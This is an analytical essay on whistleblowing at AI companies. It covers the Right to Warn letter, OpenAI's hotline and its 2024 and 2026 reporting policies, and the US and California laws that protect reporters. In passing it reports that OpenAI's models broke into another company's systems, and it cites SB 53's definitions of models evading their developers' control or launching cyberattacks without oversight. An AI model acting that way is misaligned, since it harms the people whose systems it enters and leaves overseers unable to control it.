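Saunders illustrates the second principle with an imaginary company called AICorp. In his good example, an anonymous report goes simultaneously to every member of the board, to an employee of a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. In his bad example, AICorp's whistleblower phone line reaches a single director, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

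That phone line would formalize the private approaches of 2023. One person would know the employee's identity and decide whether anyone else learned of the problem. Sending the report to several directors would prevent any one of them from suppressing it alone.

Sending reports to "every member of the board" is not ideal at OpenAI, however. Altman had rejoined the board three months before the letter, so he would have received any complaint about himself as chief executive. Anonymity might have protected the employee, but Altman could have begun explaining the problem away before the other directors had read about it. Sending such reports only to independent directors would be safer. The letter asks for a process that reaches "the company's board" but does not specify whether reports should go to all directors or only the independent ones.

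Directors may share management's wish to protect the company's reputation. A regulator has no such stake but may lack the technical knowledge to judge a report, so the independent organization would supply it. Saunders wanted this organization to have a duty to keep secrets and no incentive to play problems down. He also wanted it to be credible enough to say publicly that several people had raised confidential concerns about an issue and that the company was not behaving responsibly. Such a statement would put pressure on a company without exposing any one employee's report.

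The letter lists all three recipients, and Saunders added that they should get the report simultaneously. This is important because directors can ignore a report that only the board has without anyone else knowing. Giving an outside expert the same report makes ignoring it riskier and creates a second record of what the employee said and when.

Simultaneous reporting also has drawbacks. A company would have no chance to fix a small problem before a regulator heard about it, and each additional person who receives a description of an unrepaired security flaw adds a little risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites the letter, leaves the choice of recipient more open and mentions a company's board or a designated government body as possibilities. One recipient is probably enough for minor matters. The case for three is strongest when the danger is serious and the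 company's leaders are implicated.

The signers included former employees, who usually lose access to internal channels. The company can still sue them, and they may want to sell equity or stay on good terms with old colleagues. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes, said the biggest obstacles to criticism include confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal powers, such as making life harder for a critic's colleagues or collaborators.

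Directors would have some reason to be careful with reports from former staff, because former employees' knowledge goes out of date and some join competitors. Saunders and Ziegler both now work at Anthropic. A director should probably weigh that if she knows the source, but she can't if the report is anonymous. She would then have to check its claims on their merits, as she should with any report.

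### When an employee could go public

The fourth principle is the most contentious because it would protect employees who reveal confidential information to the public. The signers accept that once a company has an adequate process for anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent organization, employees should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public.

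Employees would therefore lose the freedom to go public first once an adequate process existed, but they could still go public if they had tried the process and it had failed. This gives companies a reason to set up such a process early, since fewer employees could then justify going straight to a journalist.

In Saunders's example, AICorp must say within 30 days how it will address a concern. An employee named Eve reports a concern, hears nothing for 30 days, and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible. Saunders considers this acceptable, but he wouldn't accept her skipping the process and posting a rant on Twitter that includes trade secrets.

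The deadline helps prevent the company from ignoring a concern, but it does less to prevent a poor answer. AICorp could write to Eve on day 29 that it has considered her concern and will take no action. The company would count that as a response, though Eve might consider it a failure. A fixed period is also too long if the model she is worried about will be released in ten days.

The letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, which is a large omission. The company could approve a bad process and punish anyone who goes around it, but if each employee decides, the condition restrains only the conscientious. The independent organization seems the best candidate, since it would have received the report and could compare the company's answer with the evidence. But that organization is part of the process the company has yet to create, so somebody else, perhaps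 a regulator or a court, would have to make the first judgment. Saunders said that the principles were not laws and that companies and lawmakers would need to work out the details.

### Trade secrets, false alarms and busy directors

Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist, but he thought the letter was a serious mistake. He said it would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", and that disclosing an AI laboratory's confidential information could be dangerous in itself. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought the researchers might reveal what they heard.

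Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had asked for her views on launches, even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but it doesn't quite address Achiam's complaint, which was about taking information outside the company.

"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, given the conditions the signers set, but Achiam has a point about trade secrets. The third principle excludes trade secrets, while the fourth, as Saunders reads it, covers all confidential information related to a concern. An employee could then reveal a training method if she thought it was necessary to explain the danger. The signers ask people to avoid unnecessary disclosure, but the employee would decide what was necessary, at least at first.

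thezvi, who was sympathetic to the letter, also thought the fourth principle went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and thought an employee facing a true emergency should break the rules and accept the consequences. He did distinguish between the possible consequences, and thought it highly reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue or blackball people for sounding the alarm. That compromise would let a company dismiss someone it could no longer trust without ruining them. It would also leave an employee's job at risk, which is the cost that many people fear most.

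False alarms are a problem for any channel, and more so for one about future harms. Someone can check the accounts if an employee reports a theft that didn't happen, but directors may have no quick way to tell whether she is wrong that a model might one day escape control. An anonymous employee also faces no consequences for being careless. But a false alarm in a confidential channel takes some hours to investigate, while the same one in a newspaper can damage a company and make the next warning easier to dismiss. The risk of false alarms is therefore a better argument against the fourth principle than against the second.

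Whether directors could keep up depends on how many people use the channel. If 2% of a company's 2,000 employees each sent one report a year, the board would get 40, or fewer than one a week. If 10% did, it would get 200, and part-time directors could not investigate them all. Someone would have to sort the reports, which brings back the risk that important ones never reach the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* proposes internal auditors who answer to directors, and they would be more trustworthy in this role than the legal department or the executives. A short log of every report, including the rejected ones, would let directors check the auditors' work.

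### OpenAI's response

OpenAI replied the same day. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also pointed to its anonymous Integrity Line and to the SSC. According to *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Financial Gazette, it also mentioned regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with company leaders.

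thezvi called the statement a non-response, which is a little harsh. The hotline was a real channel, and it had opened before anyone published the letter. But OpenAI described it as anonymous without explaining how an employee could verify that, and Bloomberg's account mentions employees and contractors but not former staff. The SSC, for its part, then included Altman and several senior managers.

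The question-and-answer sessions with the board got little attention, though they were the closest thing in OpenAI's response to direct access to directors. An employee could use one to ask about a safety test without going through her manager. But she would presumably have to ask in front of colleagues, which makes the sessions a poor place to reveal that her team leader cut the test short.

Hilton posted his thread to launch the letter, not to respond to OpenAI, though it is sometimes useful as an answer to the company's reply. He wrote that there "may be no anonymous reporting mechanisms for non-criminal activity" and that employees who disclosed confidential information might still fear being fired and sued. The first remark raises the fair question of whether the hotline would accept a report about something dangerous but legal, which OpenAI did not address in its reply. OpenAI's *Raising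 Concerns Policy* (2026) set out AI safety concerns as a category alongside misconduct only in January 2026.

Ziegler responded to OpenAI's statement, telling CNN that employees needed "the right culture and processes" to speak out in targeted ways. Like Hilton, he did not call the hotline a sham. Neither had evidence of how it worked in practice, and OpenAI published none.

### Have any companies adopted the principles?

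No major AI company appears to have publicly adopted all four principles, but several have adopted parts of them, usually without mentioning the letter. OpenAI had already dropped the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements. According to AIWI, it was the only company to get full marks from the Future of Life Institute for stating explicitly that such agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10.

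Anonymous reporting has spread further than independent reporting. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees report concerns about the framework anonymously and promises protection from retaliation. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe AI risks. Employees can report anonymously through a tool from the company NAVEX. According to AIWI, the reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy or, if they concern him, to Anthropic's president. The letter's second principle would send them to the board, regulators and an outside organization.

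At that time, four of the six major AI companies AIWI tracked still didn't publish their whistleblowing policies, including Google DeepMind, where two of the letter's signers had worked. The companies have made the least progress on the fourth principle. None is known to have promised that employees may make confidential information public if the company's own process fails. It would be surprising if one did so voluntarily, given the harm such a promise would do if an employee misjudged the danger.

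## OpenAI's hotline and written policies: how a report travels

OpenAI employees no longer have to approach a director informally to raise a safety concern. The company opened an anonymous hotline in 2024, and in January 2026 it rewrote its published rules for handling reports. The new rules cover many more safety concerns than the old ones, but OpenAI's staff still decide whether a director hears about any of them.

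### The Integrity Line

At the end of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, OpenAI promised a hotline for "all OpenAI employees and contractors". It opened in April as the Integrity Line. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a 24-hour option for employees who would rather not go to their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. They can write or speak anonymously, and OpenAI can send them questions through the same system.

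The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks in 2025 for having an outside provider operate a reporting channel. But OpenAI's own staff handle the reports and decide what kind of concern each one is and who else should see it. They are supposed to follow the Raising Concerns Policy, so the policy's wording matters more than the hotline's software.

### Three pages in October 2024

OpenAI published the first version of the policy in October 2024, before any other leading AI company had released its own. It required employees to report any suspected breach of law, regulation or company policy, for instance to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. Its examples of misconduct covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law or company policy on developing, testing or using AI safely.

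OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct and had a process for taking certain categories of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee, though it didn't name the categories. Complaints about business or policy decisions went instead to the teams responsible for the subject, and OpenAI counted research plans, product roadmaps and launches among those decisions.

If a researcher thought a launch was dangerous but couldn't point to a broken rule, her warning would therefore have gone back to the people in charge of the launch. This has some merit, since those people know the subject best. But someone who uses an anonymous hotline has usually already tried the responsible team or has a reason not to.

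The policy also lacked deadlines. People who gave their names when reporting a concern might get feedback "on a case-by-case basis", but OpenAI promised none to anonymous reporters. The policy asked staff not to investigate for themselves. That is sensible in a fraud case, where an amateur can spoil the evidence, but awkward for a safety researcher, whose job includes finding out which tests somebody ran. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the legal team's role in the reporting channels because that team would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

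### Thirteen pages in January 2026

On January 12, 2026, OpenAI replaced this text with a 13-page policy, including four pages of terms for particular countries. The policy still defines misconduct as conduct that breaks the law or company policy, or that endangers people at work. It adds a new category, the AI Safety Concern, which is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include weak safeguards against known misuse, new risks from a model's growing abilities, and gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model before release to find its flaws).

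A report of this kind counts even if nobody has broken a rule. That settles Jacob Hilton's doubt about whether the hotline would accept a report of something dangerous but legal.

In return, the reporter of an AI Safety Concern gets only a review by the Compliance team and subject matter experts, which OpenAI expressly says is not a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling, or it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC "as appropriate". The old category of business decisions therefore survives within the new one, but Compliance must now review a safety concern before sending it back, and can escalate it instead.

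OpenAI would prefer that employees raise most safety concerns through normal business channels, such as launch discussions, rather than its hotline. It recommends these channels because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. It also asks employees who disagree with a decision to "pause and reflect" on whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. This is fair advice for most disagreements, but it would have done little for the employees in 2026 whose emails to top executives went unheeded, as The New York Times reported.

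### One report under both policies

Suppose an engineer learns that a model went on sale without a test for biological risk, and that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required that test before release. The framework focuses on three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. The engineer doesn't know why nobody ran the test. She sends a short anonymous report through the Integrity Line.

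In November 2024, someone at OpenAI would first have had to decide how to classify the engineer's report. She alleges a breach of company policy on testing AI, which OpenAI gave as an example of misconduct, but she is also complaining about a launch, which it gave as an example of a business decision. Complaints about business decisions had a separate route, which OpenAI reserved for grievances that involved no alleged misconduct, so on a careful reading she should have got an investigation. But the passage on investigations mentioned only breaches of law, regulation and the Employee Handbook, and outsiders can't tell whether the handbook covered the Preparedness Framework.

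If the engineer's report had taken the other route, it could have ended up close to the team responsible for its subject, which might well have been the team that hadn't run the test. Under an earlier, beta version of the framework, OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the evaluations and reported regularly to the SAG. Since the engineer gave no name, OpenAI would not have owed her an answer.

Suppose she sends the same words on Monday, June 1, 2026. OpenAI's first example of an AI Safety Concern is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, so Compliance presumably treats her report as an AI Safety Concern. Compliance finds an expert on biological risk and tries to establish whether the right decision makers had enough information. If a senior executive knew about the missing test and chose to go ahead, Compliance could close the matter, even if the expert thinks the choice was bad. If nobody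 senior knew, Compliance has a good reason to tell somebody.

Her report would be handled differently if she had written that her manager skipped the test deliberately. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, which would be Wednesday, June 3. It checks for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The engineer should get an update within 30 days, by July 1, unless there are "extenuating circumstances". The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then decides the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".

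| | October 2024 policy | 2026 policy, as an AI Safety Concern | 2026 policy, as misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the report | Investigators, or the team in charge of the launch | Compliance, with subject matter experts | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security |
| Written check for conflicts of interest | No | No | Yes |
| The question to answer | Did someone break a rule? On the other route, whatever the team in charge chose to ask | Did the right people decide with enough information? | Did someone break a law or policy? |
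| Acknowledgment | No date | No date | June 3, as an aim |
| Next news for the engineer | None promised, since she gave no name | When the review ends | July 1, with exceptions |
| Directors who might hear | Audit Committee, for certain categories | SSC, "as appropriate" | Audit Committee, depending on seriousness |

Only the misconduct procedure includes deadlines. Compliance may acknowledge every report within two days in practice, but OpenAI promises people who report an AI Safety Concern only that it will tell them when the review is over. The model in the example is already on sale, so a review with no deadline could easily finish too late to be useful.

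### Why it matters whether anyone meant it

The engineer's two possible reports differ only in what she writes about her manager's intentions. Under the 2026 policy, intentionally breaking an OpenAI rule on AI safety is misconduct. OpenAI put the word "intentional" in both the definition and the list of examples, where it would be pointless if carelessness were enough. A lawyer could still argue that a careless breach counts, because the general definition of misconduct covers any conduct that violates company policy. The 2024 version did not require the breach to be intentional.

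A reporter often can't know what anyone intended. The engineer can see that a result is missing, but to learn whether someone left the test out on purpose, she would need to read messages and question colleagues. That is an investigator's job, and she gets an investigator only if the breach looks intentional. Compliance could solve this by checking for intent during its review and reclassifying the report if it finds any, but OpenAI's policy doesn't include that step.

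OpenAI doesn't define "intentional violation," and many real cases would probably fall between forgetting a test and secretly skipping it. For example, a manager might skip a test on purpose because he thinks the rules let him rely on last month's test of a similar model. One person in Compliance could call that an intentional violation because the manager meant to skip the test, and another could disagree because he didn't mean to break a rule.

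The distinction is reasonable, because an engineer is more likely to report a test she forgot to run if the company treats it as something to fix rather than grounds for discipline. OpenAI does not extend this leniency to other subjects. Its examples of financial misconduct include negligence, and its entry on confidential information covers any unauthorized disclosure to outsiders, with no mention of intent. Read literally, the policy counts accidentally revealing a test result as misconduct, but not accidentally omitting the test. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information.

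If the omission also broke a law on AI safety, it is misconduct regardless of intent. The law most likely to apply is California's SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that draws on parts of the Preparedness Framework to explain how the company's practices align with SB 53 and an EU code. A missed test could plausibly be a legal matter as well as an internal one.

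The wrongdoing an employee can report may also depend on location. For Ireland, OpenAI's country appendix adds gross mismanagement, negligence and actions that endanger health or safety. An engineer in Dublin might therefore get a careless omission investigated, while a colleague in San Francisco could raise the same omission only as a concern.

Wherever she works, the engineer should probably mention any genuine sign of intent she has. OpenAI protects reports based on a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred, so she doesn't need proof. If she has seen a message in which her manager suggests running the test after the launch, that may well be enough to get her an investigator.

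### Whether the report reaches a director

Of the places Compliance can send an AI Safety Concern, only the SSC consists of directors. Compliance could therefore follow the policy and escalate the engineer's report to senior leaders or the SAG without any independent director learning of it.

The route to the Audit Committee looks a little weaker on paper than it did. In 2024 OpenAI had a process for taking certain categories of concern to the committee "directly". In 2026 it "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. This could be the same practice in more cautious language, but employees can now ask only how someone judges seriousness, not which categories of concern go to the committee.

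Neither version lists a director among the people an employee can report to. Yet OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey that its policy lets whistleblowers go to a board member or a board committee. Both can be true, because under both versions employees should report misconduct in whatever way is most comfortable, and the listed channels are only examples. But an engineer who read the whole policy wouldn't learn that she could write to Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, or how to do it.

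In the same survey, OpenAI answered that its whistleblowing staff can open investigations independently, including into senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. Those are strong powers, and the company would do well to spell them out in the policy. The 2026 text commits OpenAI to handling misconduct reports "independently" but gives little more detail. If the engineer's report were about Altman, Compliance would presumably notice the conflict of interest, but she would find no separate route for it. It is also unclear who "the appropriate manager" of a chief executive is, if not the board. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI's 2025 arrangements 5 out of 10 on having a separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors.

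The current policy would probably protect someone who wrote to directors as Aschenbrenner did. OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and its definition includes subtle forms, such as deliberately isolating a colleague. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a company could easily describe an HR warning about an employee's tone that way. The employee would also have to be careful with evidence, because OpenAI classes taking documents outside its IT system as theft unless the law protects it, and an independent director may well read email outside that system.

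OpenAI added a narrower route in September 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems. Any employee may now flag a suspected case of misalignment, roughly a model acting against its developers' intentions, for the safety and alignment teams to review. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company plans to publish the most straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership, one level below the board. The January policy gives no such right to employees who are unhappy with the outcome of their reports. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers the behavior of models, so it may not help an engineer with a complaint about a manager.

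### From a ban on looking to a claim about metadata

In 2024 OpenAI prohibited its staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 policy omits that sentence. OpenAI now writes that it has "no way to access the metadata" that could identify an anonymous reporter. Metadata here would include when someone sent a message and from which network address.

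If the claim is accurate, it is worth more than the ban, but employees have to take it on trust. OpenAI does not appear to have published its terms with the hotline's provider or an independent test of the system. The Integrity Line therefore falls short of the "verifiably anonymous" channel that the Right to Warn signers wanted.

The claim also covers less than the ban did. A manager could recognize the engineer from the details of her report, without any metadata. Under the 2024 policy, just trying to work out who she was would have been a violation. In 2026, OpenAI promises to respect her request for anonymity and to share what she reports only with people who need to know, but it no longer expressly bans trying to identify her. It is hard to see why the company couldn't have kept the ban alongside the claim.

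The 2026 document also includes an internal shortcut link to the hotline. The link presumably works only on company systems, so a cautious engineer would use her own phone instead.

People who give their names when they report get more confidentiality in some countries than in others. In the EU, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorized staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. It makes no equivalent promise about consent to its American employees. In South Korea, the company may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment.

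Better wording helps only employees who know about the hotline and believe what they read. *AI Companies*, a page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign for published policies, describes interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies, a large share of whom did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system. One former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken part in training on it. The page doesn't name that person's employer, which may not be OpenAI, but employees anywhere would hesitate to take a course if their boss could learn from it that they were thinking of reporting something.

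### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

The most detailed outside review of the policy is AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published two weeks after the revision. AIWI had already evaluated the 2024 text against the EU's whistleblowing directive and Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems. It also used the Future of Life Institute's data to compare written promises with reported practice.

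Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convenes the work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer. Two others came from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German nonprofit that hosts AIWI, so the review was only partly external.

AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. AIWI reports that OpenAI said it had already begun a revision, so it is hard to know how many of the changes AIWI prompted.

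AIWI made 13 recommendations and considered 5 of them critical. By its preliminary count, the new policy significantly or partially addresses 8 of the 13, including 3 of the critical ones. The critical improvements are the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI Safety Concerns, and the new timelines and follow-up.

This count slightly overstates the progress. It combines partial and significant improvements, and AIWI itself describes the first two critical improvements as partial. AIWI also says the timelines directly answer its complaint that reporters heard nothing back, but it doesn't mention that OpenAI added them only to the misconduct procedure. They don't apply to reports in the new AI Safety Concern category.

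AIWI's list of remaining gaps is more useful than its count:

- Employees can't tell whether they could enforce the ban on retaliation in court, beyond what the law already gives them.
- OpenAI doesn't rule out using attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold conversations with its lawyers. An employee who sued over retaliation might never see how the company had discussed her report.
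- It is unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.
- A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct path to the SSC.
- OpenAI doesn't commit to measuring how well the system works or to reporting on it to the board, employees or the public.
- Several specific duties under SB 53 are missing from the text, though OpenAI may carry them out anyway.

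The lack of an appeal matters most for reaching the board. If Compliance closes the engineer's report because the right people made the decision, she can't ask a director to review it. The Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it graded, including OpenAI, a zero for appeals.

Publishing statistics on reports ought to be easier. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which slightly more than half published statistics on whistleblowing cases, whereas no major AI company does. A yearly count of how many safety concerns Compliance received, and how many it passed to the SSC, would reveal no trade secrets and would help employees judge whether concerns reach directors.

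AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. That appears to be true, but most competitors publish nothing comparable. The Information reported that one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic's policy is narrower, covering only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but it is clearer about which executive reads a report first.

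AIWI praised the revision but still advised insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious internally. It warned that well-informed employees might avoid the channel, particularly for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks. After the October dismissals, its co-founder Koch and two co-authors were blunter, arguing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behavior. As of December 2026, neither the fuller evaluation that AIWI promised nor a later revision of the policy appears to be public.

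### Measured against the Right to Warn principles

The four principles in the Right to Warn letter are a good test of OpenAI's policies because most of the people who wrote them had worked at OpenAI. The company never agreed to the principles, so it hasn't broken a promise by falling short of them.

| Principle | What OpenAI offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism over risks, and no punishment through equity | OpenAI dropped the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers in 2024 and gave up canceling vested equity. Mutual nondisparagement agreements remain | Mostly met, though outside this policy |
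| 2. A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organization | An anonymous hotline that Compliance manages. The SSC hears "as appropriate". Employees may go to regulators separately. No independent organization gets a copy | Partly met |
| 3. A culture of open criticism that protects trade secrets | OpenAI encourages debate inside the company. Confidentiality agreements limit what employees can tell the public | Partly met, mainly inside the company |
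| 4. No retaliation for going public after other processes fail | Protection where the law requires it, as in the EU | Not met in the United States |

OpenAI's policies have improved most clearly on reporting to regulators. The company now tells employees that they may go to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California Attorney General, without notifying OpenAI first. The SEC whistleblowers had described a rule that required employees to get the company's consent beforehand.

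The signers wanted the anonymous process to be open to former employees, but outside the EU the policy covers only people who currently work for OpenAI or provide services to it. OpenAI acknowledged in the Future of Life Institute survey that former staff have fewer ways to report.

OpenAI's survey answers described broader protection for public disclosure than its policy does. It chose the option that it fully protects disclosures to outside parties, which included journalists in the question's wording, and the Future of Life Institute gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media. That grade is hard to reconcile with the note OpenAI attached to its answer, which mentioned only government agencies, or with its concession elsewhere in the survey that its confidentiality clauses could affect "some forms of public disclosure".

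OpenAI defends the limit by distinguishing between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, which it says are especially sensitive because its technology is important to national security. That is a good argument for keeping a training method secret, but a weaker one for keeping quiet about a skipped test, which an employee could often describe without helping a competitor.

In Europe, OpenAI already has to accept something close to the fourth principle. The appendix to its policy explains that EU law may protect an employee who goes public if she reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. The law may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation. An engineer in Paris could use those exceptions to tell a journalist about the missing test. OpenAI's policy offers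 no equivalent to her colleague in San Francisco who has the same evidence and the same unanswered report.

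## What the law protects and what it requires of OpenAI

OpenAI can rewrite its Raising Concerns Policy at any time, so an employee who wants protection she can enforce in court must rely on the law. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. Sayidali and colleagues write that federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of legal violations. An engineer who thinks a launch is lawful but dangerous can easily fall outside all of these protections.

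California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It closes part of this gap by requiring OpenAI to share certain employees' reports with its directors.

### The risk of reporting only inside the company

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers. But the law defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation, as SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* explains. In February 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in Digital Realty Trust v. Somers that an employee who reports only inside the company doesn't meet this definition. All nine justices agreed with the result, according to Willamette Law Online's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018).

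If an engineer emails a director that she believes OpenAI misled investors about its safety tests, and her manager then fires her, she has no claim under Dodd-Frank. She might have had one if she had also written to the SEC first. An employee who knows this has a reason to contact the regulator before the board, though most companies would want employees to go to the board first.

The Court thought the ban on retaliation would still protect many people. It noted that about 80 percent of those who won SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally first, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. But only people who go to the SEC can win an award, so the figure leaves out everyone whose employer fired them before they did.

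The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 can protect an employee who complains internally about a securities violation if she files a complaint with the Department of Labor in time, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*. But the act covers people who work for publicly traded companies, their subsidiaries or their contractors, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Staff at a privately held company can't rely on it. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank protects someone whose concern is unrelated to investors.

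### California's general whistleblower law

Employees in California have broader protection under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). The section applies to every industry and, unlike Dodd-Frank, protects internal reports. An employer may not punish an employee for reporting information to a government agency, "a person with authority over the employee" or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, but doesn't have to be right. The legislature extended the ban on retaliation to internal reports in 2013, according to the California Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*

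An employer who retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies, and a court can order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees. However, the section doesn't protect people who reveal trade secrets. A company that says it fired someone for a leak, as OpenAI has done more than once, could try to use that exception.

It is also unclear whether the section covers a letter to an independent director. Such a director isn't an employee, so the letter would be covered only if the director counted as a person with authority over the writer. A court might well find that the director does, since the board outranks every manager. But a single director usually can't give an engineer orders, and the legislature didn't mention directors.

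### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

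The law gives special protections to "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident could be a theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, or a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. OpenAI doesn't restrict which employees can use its anonymous channel for these reports, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company may consider all its employees covered.

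A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

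- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These thresholds leave some strange gaps. LawAI points out that a danger to 49 people would not count, and neither would a danger to hundreds if they were likely to die in separate incidents. The law also excludes harm from lawful federal government activity, and it doesn't count a fall in the value of the company's shares as property damage.

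The law protects covered employees who report a danger, even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet. San Francisco Public Press reported that most of the safety problems the law protects people for reporting must already have caused injury or death, but that seems to be a misreading. The legislature used its list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, to define which employees are covered, not what they may report.

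SB 53 protects reports to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists, even in an emergency. The law doesn't define "federal authority," and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

A frontier developer also breaks the law by signing a contract that prevents these reports, even if it never enforces the contract. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 works similarly for reports about securities.

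### The duty to tell directors

A large frontier developer must give covered employees "a reasonable internal process" for reporting these dangers and violations anonymously. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once each quarter.

That last requirement of SB 53 makes sharing a qualifying report with OpenAI's directors a legal obligation, whereas the company's own policy has Compliance pass safety concerns to the SSC "as appropriate". The directors should get it together with the company's response, so they can see whether management dealt with the problem or merely closed the report. This is one of the SB 53 duties missing from OpenAI's policy.

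Quarterly sharing can still be slow. If OpenAI shared its reports on April 1 and then not again until September 30, it would arguably have met the requirement in both quarters. An engineer who reported a problem on April 2 could then get five monthly updates before any director heard about it, and the model she was worried about might have been on sale for most of that time. The company can tell directors sooner, and it should when the danger is urgent.

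If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But the law doesn't expressly forbid the company to do so, and the other officers would still receive the report. The exception also covers only reports that allege wrongdoing. Altman is both an officer and a director, so he would receive a report that described a dangerous decision without accusing him of wrongdoing.

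The law also leaves some doubt about which directors OpenAI must inform. It refers to the developer's directors, but since the 2025 recapitalization OpenAI has had one board for the Foundation and another for the for-profit Group. If the Group is legally the developer, SB 53 may not require OpenAI to send anything to the SSC, which is a committee of the Foundation. In practice, the company could easily give the SSC the same reports it gives the Group's board.

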